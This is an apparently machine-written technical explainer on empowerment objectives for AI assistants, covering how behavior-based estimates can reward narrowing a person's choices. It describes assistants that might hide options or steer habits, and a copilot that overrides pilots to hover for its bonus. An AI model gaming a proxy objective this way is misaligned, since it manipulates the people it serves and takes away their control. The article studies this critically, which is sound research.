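# Whether behavior-based estimates of human empowerment reward narrowing a person's action repertoire

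## What empowerment measures, and what a record of behavior can show

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence its own future through its actions. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots. The paper argues that an agent with no particular task can still do well by seeking situations in which its actions make a noticeable difference. Examples are having money, for a person, and having high rank, for a chimpanzee looking for a mate.

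Later work applied the measure to other people. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained artificial assistants to raise a human's empowerment, so that an assistant could be useful without first working out what the human wanted. But the original definition concerns what a person could do, while an assistant mostly has a record of what the person does. Some measures computed from such a record go up when the person settles into habits or stops using some of their options. Depending on the details of the formula, an assistant trained on one of these measures might earn reward for making people more predictable.

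### Entropy, mutual information and channels

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives, on average, about another. For an action A and a later state S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

where H(S′|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. If a person flips a light switch up and down equally often and the lamp always obeys, switch and lamp share 1 bit. If the bulb is dead they share none. The two forms always give the same number, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, point out. They are useful for different purposes, though. By the first form, mutual information is high when outcomes vary and each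 action has a reliable outcome. By the second, it is high when actions vary and an observer could work back from the outcome to the action.

A channel is the set of probabilities p(s′|a) that each action a leads to each state s′. For example, a switch with a loose wire that lights the lamp nine times in ten is a noisy channel. The channel describes how the world responds to the switch, but not how often anyone uses it. Mutual information depends on both the channel and the probabilities p(a) with which a person chooses each action.

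### The 2005 definition

Klyubin and colleagues removed the dependence on p(a) by taking a maximum. Empowerment, in their definition, is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The maximum is taken over every probability distribution on the available actions, so it depends only on the channel. In the general version, A is a sequence of n actions, fixed in advance, and S′ is the sensor reading n steps later. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer on measures of this kind, gives the same definition.

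When every action has one certain outcome, capacity is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of four neighboring cells or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits for two. A hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result give 0 bits. Actions count only through effects that the sensor registers. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as two actions if the sensor registers the hand, but as one if it registers only the page.

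The companion paper describes empowerment as what the agent could do in principle, which is "in general different from the actual change the agent inflicts". The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment. The agent doesn't have to follow it, so Du and colleagues call it a probing distribution.

### The same formula under a person's own behavior

Instead of maximizing over action distributions, we can use the person's policy, the probabilities π(a|s) with which they actually choose each action in each situation s. This gives the mutual information between the person's actions and what follows, averaged over the situations they meet. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) named this quantity effective empowerment and made it an objective for training assistants. For a given channel, it can equal the capacity but never exceed it.

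Assistants end up with the second quantity mostly because they cannot set a person's actions. An artificial agent can measure its own channel by running every motor command, in the world or in a simulator, noting what follows, and finding the maximum with a standard method such as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Klyubin and colleagues remark that capacity requires complete control over the input, and Salge and colleagues add that the relevant probabilities come from setting the action, and may differ from those found by watching. An assistant cannot make somebody walk into every room, or send every email they might conceivably send, to see what would happen. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives much the same reason for its choice, which is that the only available samples come from the current behavior of the human and the assistant. Computation is also an obstacle. Ellis,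 Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, note that the 2005 definition requires a search over sequences of actions, and that mutual information itself is hard to compute in large environments or over long horizons.

One can also argue that the second quantity is the better target, because capacity includes things nobody wants to do. A cook could tip every dish onto the floor, and an assistant that maximizes capacity is rewarded for keeping that possible. Effective empowerment covers only the states a person's own behavior leads toward, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents as an advantage. But this means it also leaves out whatever the person has given up or never learned to do.

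Effective empowerment also depends on what the person does after the current action. The 2005 definition takes the whole sequence of actions as the input, but the newer one takes only the current action. Since S′ may lie many steps ahead, the person's later actions become part of the channel. For example, suppose a person picks one of two rooms at random and a minute later either stays or switches. The first choice carries 0 bits about where they end up if they switch half the time, 0.53 bits if they switch one time in ten, and 1 bit if they never switch. The later choice loses exactly as much information as the earlier one gains, so the effect on a total depends on how a system weights the steps.

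A record of a habit can't show on its own whether the person could have acted differently. If someone turns left at a junction a thousand times, the log is the same whether the road to the right is open or blocked by a wall, but capacity is 1 bit if the road is open and 0 if it is blocked. Calculating capacity therefore requires something besides the log, such as a map, a simulator or an assumption about what people can do.

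The other limit is that mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of influence. If someone opens an umbrella whenever the sky darkens, umbrellas will predict wet pavements in a log of their behavior. Comparing only moments with the same sky removes this false link, but if the log doesn't include the sky, the person's regularity inflates the estimate. Suppose dark and clear skies are equally common and rain follows every dark sky but no clear one. Someone who judges the sky correctly three times in four would appear to have 0.19 bits of control over whether the pavement gets wet, and someone who always judges it correctly would appear to have a full bit, although neither has any influence on it.

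### Three actions and two rooms

The two quantities can differ even when the record is perfect. For example, a person stands in a hall with one room on the left and one on the right. They have three actions: go left, go right, or toss a coin to decide which room to enter.

If they use all three actions equally often, they end up in each room half the time, so H(S′) is 1 bit. They toss the coin a third of the time, and each toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(S′|A) is 1/3 bit. Effective empowerment is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 bits. If they give up the coin and use the other two actions equally, they still end up in each room half the time, but the action now determines the room, so effective empowerment rises to 1 bit. If they always go left, H(S′) and effective empowerment both fall to 0. Capacity is 1 bit in all three cases, because they could always mix left and right evenly, and with only two rooms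 it can't exceed 1 bit.

The second form of the formula explains the rise. Giving up the coin reduces the variety of the person's actions, H(A), from 1.58 bits to 1. It also reduces the ambiguity about which action they took, H(A|S′), from 0.92 bits to 0, because an observer who finds them in the left room can now tell that they chose it rather than used the coin. Ambiguity is subtracted from variety, so losing 0.92 bits of ambiguity and 0.58 bits of variety gives a gain of about 0.33 bits.

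| How the person acts | Entropy of actions | Effective empowerment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right and coin equally | 1.58 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Left and right equally, no coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Left and coin equally, never right | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Left 60%, right 20%, coin 20% | 1.37 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Coin 60%, left 20%, right 20% | 1.37 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dropping one of three actions can thus raise the value or halve it, depending on which action is dropped. Using the actions less evenly can raise it slightly or lower it considerably. The entropy of the actions does not determine the value, since two rows with the same entropy can have very different values.

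What does settle it, at least for small changes, is how much each action contributes. Define the contribution of action a as

d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

which is large when the action makes some outcome much likelier than it usually is. Effective empowerment is the average of d(a) over the person's policy. With all three actions in equal use, left and right contribute 1 bit each and the coin contributes 0. If a person does one thing slightly less often, and everything else proportionally more, the total rises when that thing contributed less than the average and falls when it contributed more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 8*, from a 2010 course on information theory, gives the matching condition for the maximum: every action in use contributes exactly C, and no unused action would contribute more. For a person already at that point, no narrowing can help. The room for a gain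 is the gap between their effective empowerment and the capacity, and someone who acts erratically has a wide gap.

Many actions can be removed without lowering capacity. The same lecture shows that reaching capacity never takes more actions than there are outcomes, so two rooms need at most two actions. *Intrinsic Capacity* (2017), a technical paper on channels, proves that an action can be dropped without losing any capacity if its outcome probabilities are a mixture of those of other actions. A coin toss between left and right is an even mixture of the two, so it can be dropped.

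This also means that capacity does not reward variety for its own sake, since it stays at 1 bit whether or not the person has the coin. Removing an action can raise effective empowerment, but it can never raise capacity, because the maximum is then taken over fewer distributions.

The same effect occurs when every action has a certain outcome. On the endless grid, 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells, and some cells have more routes to them than others. A person who picks evenly among all 25 sequences lands on the nearby cells too often and scores 3.54 bits. A person who keeps one route to each cell and drops the other 12 sequences from their repertoire scores the maximum of 3.70 bits.

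### What "narrowing" can mean

In the examples so far, a person uses fewer actions or uses the same ones less evenly. People also use "narrowing" to describe two other changes, which affect the formulas differently.

A person's behavior can narrow by becoming more consistent within each situation. Suppose a lamp in the hall shows red or green equally often, and the person always goes left on red and right on green. Over a day they use both actions equally, and the action and the room they reach share 1 bit of information. Within each situation, however, their choice is fully determined, so H(A|S) is 0 and so is effective empowerment. If they follow the lamp nine times in ten, effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. A measure that pools all situations would give 1 bit in both cases, so the measured effect of habit depends on whether the calculation treats each situation separately. Capacity does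 not have this problem. Salge and colleagues report that ignoring the situation can lower average empowerment or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. That guarantee requires actions to be chosen independently of the situation, a condition that habits violate.

The other is a loss of outcomes, where the person can reach fewer states but their habits may stay the same. On the grid, an agent taking five steps can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues found that this falls to 5.86 bits right next to an immovable box, because the box cuts off some cells. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment rises to as high as 7.79 bits.

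Capacity falls when outcomes disappear in this way, but effective empowerment, the behavior-based measure, can rise if the person's behavior changes at the same time. For example, the coin in the hall could be replaced with "wander", an action that leads to the left room, the right room or a garden with equal probability and is the only way into the garden. A person who uses all three actions equally has 0.86 bits of effective empowerment, against a capacity of 1.03. If someone takes wandering away and the person then divides their time equally between the two rooms, they can no longer reach the garden. Their effective empowerment still rises to 1.00, while capacity falls to 1.00.

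### Telling an incentive from an error

Even if a person's empowerment score rises as their action repertoire shrinks, an assistant does not necessarily have a reason to shrink it. Four questions determine whether the assistant has such a reason.

1. Does the exact quantity rise, if one computes it from the true probabilities with no estimation error?
2. Can the assistant cause the narrowing?
3. Does training credit the assistant for it?
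4. Or does only the estimate move, while the exact quantity stays put or falls?

Three yeses to the first three questions make a real incentive. A yes to the fourth makes an estimator artifact.

Suppose the person in the hall picks a room with an app, and an assistant decides which buttons appear on the screen. If the assistant hides the coin button and the person then uses the other two equally, the assistant has raised the exact value from 0.67 to 1 bit. If the training process scores later sessions and attributes the higher score to the decision about the buttons, the assistant has an incentive to hide the button. Small changes to the setup can remove this incentive. A simulated human who presses buttons with fixed probabilities, whatever the screen shows, cannot acquire a habit, so the answer to the second question is no, although the assistant may still be able to steer such a human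 toward situations where their fixed habits score well. If the developers train the assistant only on old logs, its choices never alter the behavior in the data, and answering the third question requires checking exactly what the training rewards.

A short record can produce artifacts. If the person presses each of the three buttons once and the coin lands left, every action appears to have a certain outcome, and a simple count gives 0.92 bits instead of the exact 0.67. A missing variable can also produce artifacts, as in the umbrella log. Learned estimators add their own errors, which are sometimes obvious. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used neural networks to estimate effective empowerment from the text of agents' sessions, and got an average of −0.094 bits for failed login attempts. The exact quantity cannot be negative,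 and they attribute the negative value to the approximation.

Most artifacts do not show up as an impossible number, and they can still do harm. Training maximizes the estimate, so an assistant may learn to create the conditions under which the estimator errs. Artifacts and real incentives need different remedies. More data or a better estimator should shrink an artifact, but a real incentive would remain even with a perfect estimator, so it calls for a different objective or limits on what the assistant can change.

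## Assistance via Empowerment (2020): an estimate that ignores how the person behaves

Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn to raise a person's empowerment while the person used it. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), scores a situation by simulating random actions and measuring how much the outcomes differ. The person's own choices play no part in the score, so it doesn't rise just because they settle into a habit. Du and colleagues chose this design because exact capacity takes too long to compute outside small worlds.

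### Computing capacity exactly

The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, needs the full set of probabilities p(s′|a). Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe it as a loop, which in bits runs as follows:

1. Make every action equally likely. For a longer horizon, each "action" is a whole sequence of actions.
2. Compute the contribution d(a) of each action, as defined earlier.
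3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the contributions under the new probabilities to estimate the capacity. Go back to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

In the hall with two rooms, left and right contribute 1 bit each and the coin contributes 0, so each round doubles the weight of left and right relative to the coin. The coin's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. Mutual information rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, and approaches 1.

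Salge, Glackin and Polani note in their 2013 introduction that no action may start with a probability of 0, because the algorithm can never raise it. If the algorithm started from the habits of a person who never goes right, it would never find the room on the right.

The algorithm works well when there are few sequences to compare. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) applied it to a four-room gridworld, with up to nine moves per step and a horizon of five steps, and it typically converged in three or four rounds. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Six possible actions give about 60 million sequences of ten steps. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the work per round grows with the square of that number, which is about 3.7 quadrillion, and the whole computation gives the value of only one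 state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) calls the algorithm unsuitable for online use in robots.

### Counting end states, and measuring their spread

Du and colleagues used two substitutes. Their first test was in a gridworld where each move has only one possible outcome, so capacity is the logarithm of the number of end states the person can reach. They simulated 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different end states, where an end state includes the positions of the person and of some movable blocks. Random actions can estimate capacity itself because each end state counts once, however many trajectories reach it. On the endless grid described earlier, counting every reachable cell gives the full capacity, although random steps carry slightly less information than that.

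The counting method comes from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), which used it for agents that dig and build in a world of blocks. The method tends to miss rare end states. If a random sequence reaches an end state with probability p, then m samples include that state at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For an end state that one sequence in 1,000 reaches, this probability is 63% with 1,000 samples and 1% with ten.

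Counting distinct final positions doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere new. For Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, Du and colleagues simulated 10 random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the final positions as the score, which they call a proxy for empowerment. They checked the proxy against the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both measures were highest with the pendulum upright.

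Variance measures how far apart the end points are, so a few distant points can have a higher variance than many close ones. Two equally likely end points 10 meters apart have a variance of 25, while ten spaced evenly along one meter have a variance of about 0.1. If the person can reach each point reliably, capacity is 1 bit in the first case and 3.32 bits in the second.

### Why a habit leaves the score unchanged

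AvE adds the score to whatever other reward the assistant has:

R = R_original + c_emp · E(s)

Here E(s) is the estimated empowerment of the person in state s, and c_emp is a weight the developers choose. E(s) depends on the state, the rules of the simulated world and the random draws, but not on the person's policy π(a|s). At the junction described earlier, someone who always turns left therefore gets the same score as someone who alternates, and a wall across the road to the right lowers the score for both.

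So in any given state, narrowing the person's action repertoire does not raise the exact empowerment or, apart from sampling error, the estimate. Narrowing can still affect the assistant's total reward, which also depends on which states the person ends up in.

### Results in the gridworld and in Lunar Lander

In the gridworld, blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal, and the assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared AvE with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the goal from the person's moves. They ran 100 trials per condition and counted a trial as a failure after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

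| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| AvE, counting end states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| AvE, variance | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
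| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference fails when the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and both are stuck. AvE would move the block because the block reduces the number of places the person can go, but the route to the goal is slower. Because the simulated person always heads straight for the goal, they can't pick up habits from the assistant, so the experiment can't show whether AvE would encourage any.

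In Lunar Lander, the assistant is a copilot that can replace the player's commands. It receives the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the landing site. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the variance bonus and one without. Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a statistically significant difference.

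The survey results on control are less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, players rated the statement that they had sufficient control over the lander's movement 4.7 on average with the better copilot and 3.6 with the other. The averages for the statement that the copilot often overrode useful controls were 4.5 and 5.35, so even with the better copilot, players leaned slightly toward agreeing. After a correction for the number of questions, the only difference that remained significant was on whether the copilot made parts of the task easier.

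### How narrowing can still enter

Suppose a person walks around a bounded grid, and the assistant's reward at each step is the number of cells the person can reach in one step, measured in bits. In the open they can reach five cells (2.32 bits), but in a corner they can reach only three (1.58 bits). If they split their time evenly between corners and open cells, the reward averages 1.95 bits per step. If they stop visiting corners, the average rises to 2.32, even though each cell's score is unchanged and the person uses less of the grid. The assistant therefore has an incentive to keep the person out of corners if it can.

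Du and colleagues similarly found that in Lunar Lander, when c_emp is too high, the copilot tends to override the pilot and hover. Random thrusts spread the lander's final position more widely in open air than near the ground, and the bonus arrives at every step, so the copilot keeps receiving it while the lander stays up. With the much smaller weight used in the study, the copilot still landed, but players' comments suggested that it gave them more stability and less left and right thrust. Most players could work with this, and the higher landing rate suggests that the added stability often outweighed the lost thrust.

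Hovering reflects both a real incentive and an artifact of the estimator. A lander in the air can reach more places than one about to touch down, so even exact capacity would favor staying up. But the published algorithm applies its simulated thrusts directly to the lander, without passing them through the copilot. If the copilot ignored every command, the pilot's capacity would be 0, yet the score would stay high because the simulated thrusts would still move the lander. Effective empowerment, which is based on the pilot's actual commands, would fall to 0 and so reflect a loss of control that the AvE score does not.

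A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that an assistant's actions can change how the person behaves. The reviewer warned that an overly aggressive copilot might do this, and that someone could manipulate people by adjusting how aggressive it is. The reviewer ended by noting that the author response did not address these concerns. Landing rates and survey answers can't show whether the copilot changed how players behaved, since a player's commands could become less varied while both improve.

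Du and colleagues did respond to other criticisms. They acknowledge in the published paper that an assistant that mostly optimizes empowerment can prevent landing, and that general empowerment is not the best objective when the assistant can infer the person's goal accurately. They suggest combining empowerment with goal inference.

### Unused options and noise

Like exact capacity, AvE counts options people would never use. Du and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that can open four doors, one of them too small for the person and another leading to the same place as a third. Opening those two adds nothing to the person's empowerment, so the measure excludes impossible and redundant options, but it has no way to exclude unwanted ones. Salge and colleagues describe a digging agent that can't climb. It usually stays on the surface because it could never get back out of a hole, but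 its estimated empowerment includes all the places it could reach by digging down. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* objects that AvE doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals, and reports that AvE did worse than a random controller on harder gridworlds.

The variance score also can't tell control from noise. The total variance of the final position has two parts:

Var(S′) = Var(E[S′|A]) + E[Var(S′|A)]

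The first part comes from differences between actions, and the second is the randomness that remains once the action is known. Only the first reflects control, but AvE rewards both. Suppose that in one place a person can step exactly 1 meter left or right, while in another the wind blows them 3 meters left or right at random, whatever they do. The windy place has a variance of 9 and a capacity of 0 bits, while the calm one has a variance of 1 and a capacity of 1 bit. Another reviewer noted that a wheelchair designed to empower its user might jaywalk rather than use a crosswalk, because jaywalking has many more possible outcomes.

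Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes a high signal-to-noise ratio and the same amount of noise in every state. The second assumption matters because the second part of the formula doesn't affect which state scores higher if it is the same in every state. They acknowledge that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

### Uniform actions with the noise removed

Random probing can separate control from noise. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) detects when a robot can affect an object by calculating the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next state. The calculation treats all actions as equally likely, so the result doesn't depend on the robot's actual policy. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which removes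 the noise. In a task where the robot has to knock an object toward a target, this measure identified moments of influence with an average precision of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The entropy of the outcome, which includes noise just as AvE's variance does, reached 0.47. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a uniform distribution in the same way to measure influence between agents.

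Seitzer and colleagues prove that if actions and outcomes are related under one policy that gives every action some chance, they are related under all such policies. Uniform probing can therefore show whether a person has any influence, regardless of their habits. The measured amount of influence still depends on the list of actions. In an example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of 100 actions lead to the same state. Capacity is 1 bit, but the mutual information under uniform probing is only about 0.08 bits.

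If an assistant removed 98 of the duplicates, the uniform value would rise to 1 bit. Hiding the coin button in the hall would also raise it, if the calculation covered only the buttons on the screen. An assistant rewarded with this measure would gain nothing from changing only the person's habits, but it could gain from taking options away. A count of reachable end states would not reward either removal, since the person can reach two states before and after.

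A person's habits can also affect the estimate through the recorded data. Du and colleagues could try any action in a simulator. Seitzer and colleagues instead learn the effects of actions from recorded experience, and they warn that the recorded actions must overlap with those used for probing, because otherwise the model has to predict the results of actions it has never seen. A person who has stopped using an action leaves no new examples of it, so even a uniform probe may give a wrong value for that action.

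## Skill-learning agents: rewards that favor behavior the model already recognizes

An estimate of mutual information that relies on a model learned from recorded behavior can score rare actions too low, so an agent that maximizes the estimate can raise it by avoiding those actions. Researchers have studied this error most closely in artificial agents that learn skills without being given a task. In small simulated worlds, researchers can compare what such an agent learns to do with everything it could have learned.

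### A lower bound from a decoder

The form I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′) requires p(a|s′), the probability that the agent took action a, given that state s′ followed. In large environments this is usually too hard to calculate. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, replaced it with q(a|s′), a learned model that infers the action from the outcome. They call this model a decoder. The estimate is then

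Ĩ = H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|s′)]

where E is the average over the actions the agent takes and the states that follow. Since H(A|S′) is −E[log₂ p(a|s′)], the difference between the true value and the estimate is

I − Ĩ = E[log₂ p(a|s′) − log₂ q(a|s′)]

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is 0 only when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Ĩ is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information and falls short of it by the decoder's error.

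Barber and Agakov maximize the bound by alternating two steps. The first holds the decoder fixed and changes the process that turns inputs into outputs, and the second refits the decoder to the result. Because Ĩ equals the true mutual information minus the decoder's error, the first step can raise Ĩ either by increasing the true mutual information or by moving toward cases that the current decoder handles well. In the latter case, Ĩ can rise even while the true mutual information falls.

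Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the bound to estimate empowerment, with a decoder trained on the agent's past interactions. They compared the estimates with those from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in worlds of at most 400 states. In a two-room world, the estimates rose and fell almost exactly with the true values (correlation 1.00), although the values themselves matched less closely (R² = 0.90). Both methods put the highest empowerment in the same places, so an agent would behave the same way under either. The decoder's error has little effect on the agent's behavior when it is similar everywhere, but it can mislead the agent when the decoder has been trained on much more of some behaviors than others.

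### Four actions, then three

Suppose an agent uses four actions equally often, and each leads with certainty to a different state. The mutual information between actions and states is 2 bits. If the decoder always gives the action taken a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 2 + log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit.

Now suppose the agent gives up one action. The decoder has fewer actions to tell apart and more examples of each, and it gives the correct action a probability of 0.9. The true value falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, but the estimate rises to 1.58 + log₂ 0.9 = 1.43 bits.

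| Actions in equal use | Probability the decoder gives the right action | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.85 |

The last row shows that this is an artifact of the estimator. Keeping all four actions would score highest if the decoder handled them as well as it handles three.

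The table also shows that an agent whose estimate is already positive can't gain by becoming completely stereotyped, because an agent that always does the same thing has a true value of 0, and a lower bound can't exceed the true value on average. An agent can gain this way if the decoder does worse than chance, which makes the estimate negative. If the decoder gave the right one of four actions a probability of only 0.2, the estimate would be −0.32 bits, and dropping to a single action would raise it to 0. Barber and Agakov got negative bounds from a few poor decoders, and left them out of a plot for clarity. This limit can also fail if developers score a decoder on the examples they used to fit it, since it may have memorized them. The limit doesn't automatically apply to other kinds of estimate, such as the contrastive estimators in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*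 or the cross-entropy upper bounds that Ellis and colleagues use.

An agent can also narrow its behavior without giving up any action. Mohamed and Rezende derive the action probabilities that maximize the bound for a given decoder, and these favor actions the decoder recognizes. In the simplest version of their formula, when each action always has the same outcome, an action's probability is proportional to the probability the decoder gives it. If the decoder gives each of three actions a probability of 0.9 when it occurs, but a fourth only 0.2, the estimate is 1.31 bits when all four are used equally. The formula cuts the fourth action's share from 25% to 7%, which raises the estimate to 1.54 bits but lowers the true value from 2 bits to 1.84. The decoder then gets fewer examples of the fourth action to learn from.

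### Skills instead of actions

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used the same bound to train agents that have no task reward. Their method, DIAYN, works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a label z at random from a fixed list of N labels.
2. Let the agent act for the whole episode under a policy that depends on z. The behavior that goes with one label is a skill.
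3. Ask the decoder, which these papers call a discriminator, to infer z from each state the agent visits.
4. Reward the agent with log₂ q(z|s) + log₂ N, and train the decoder on the same states.

The reward is log₂ N when the decoder is certain and right, and 0 when it does no better than chance. DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and do flips. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the mutual information between labels and states can be read as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills.

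An earlier method, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), lets the agent learn how often to use each skill. It can choose a skill more often when the decoder identifies that skill well, because the reward is then high. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with 50 labels and found that it cut the effective number of skills, calculated from the entropy of the labels, about tenfold. They call this a "Matthew Effect", in which the agent practices the skills that are already distinct and the others never get the training that would make them distinct. Some of the lost skills may have been redundant, like the coin toss in the hall, and dropping those does no harm. But a skill that is redundant early in training might have become useful with practice.

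DIAYN avoids this collapse by keeping all labels equally likely, so every label stays in use. But the skills can still be limited to a small part of the environment.

### Why unfamiliar states score too low

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, explain how this crowding happens. When an agent reaches a new state, the decoder has no data about it, so it is likely to give a wrong or uncertain answer. The reward is then low, even if one skill reaches that state reliably and no other skill goes there. The agent learns to avoid the state, so the decoder never gets the data it needs. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration.

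Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) calculate the penalty in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*. They assume that the decoder gives all K skills equal probability in a state it has never seen, so the reward is 0. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the reward is close to log K. With eight skills, an agent that leaves such a state for a new one loses about 3 bits of reward at that step. The loss would be larger if the decoder confidently predicted the wrong skill in the new state.

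The decoder can be uncertain for two reasons. Several skills may really lead to the same state, in which case the agent deserves a low reward. Or the decoder may lack data, in which case the low reward is an artifact. To separate the two, Strouse and colleagues train several decoders from different random starting points and add a bonus for disagreement:

bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

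Suppose there are two skills and two decoders. In a new state, one decoder gives the first skill a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bonus is 0.53 bits. If both decoders have learned that the two skills visit the state equally often, both predict 0.5 and the bonus is 0. It is also 0 if both predict 0.9. The bonus rewards states where more data would help, and it shrinks as the decoders agree more.

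Strouse and colleagues first tested the bonus in a gridworld of four connected rooms, where an agent could learn at most 103 skills that each end in a different place. Without the bonus, agents learned no more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With it, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with the best runs reaching about 90. A simpler bonus for ending in rarely visited states worked about as well in this small gridworld.

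They then ran tests on 57 Atari games, with 64 skill labels. The table shows the number of games in which each change improved on the same method without it. Random network distillation is a general bonus for novelty.

| Change | Games with more skills | More than 5 extra skills | More than 10 extra skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement bonus | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several decoders, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
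| Random network distillation | 28 | 2 | 1 |

Random network distillation did no better than chance, which Strouse and colleagues attribute to the skill reward changing as the decoder learns. Researchers developed exploration bonuses of this kind for rewards that stay the same.

The number of skills is calculated from the estimate itself, as 2 raised to the average reward, so a better decoder could increase it without any change in what the agent does. But other measurements support the same conclusion as these counts. In the gridworld, the skills learned with the bonus reached more of the possible goals. In a subset of Atari games where Strouse and colleagues could track the agent's position, the bonus increased the number of places the agent visited during training.

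### Decoder error is only part of the problem

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar behavior in gridworlds, where DIAYN agents often stayed in corners or other regions that were easy to tell apart, but it limits this conclusion to the settings it tested. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes the same loop in robot training and adopts the disagreement bonus.

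Even a perfect decoder would not remove the problem entirely, because mutual information with a fixed number of labels reaches its maximum as soon as every skill is distinguishable. If one of two skills always steps left and the other always steps right, their behavior already provides the full 1 bit of information about the label, so walking to opposite ends of a building would not increase the mutual information. Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that a slight difference is enough to distinguish two skills, which is one reason they also reward random actions.

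Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that DIAYN's exact objective can also discourage exploration. In their five-state example, only one opening action reveals a hidden fact about how the environment works. They calculate the objective directly, without a learned decoder, and show that every set of skills that maximizes it takes the revealing action at most half the time.

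Some successful systems no longer maximize the plain bound. METRA, a leading method from 2024, replaced mutual information with a different measure of dependence. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) showed that METRA's reward is close to a mutual-information bound with one term removed. That term, which they call an anti-exploration term, compares the agent's movements with randomly drawn skills. Their own simpler method, which also omits the term, performed about as well as METRA on most tasks. When they included the term, the method failed to discover skills in a test with a simulated four-legged robot.

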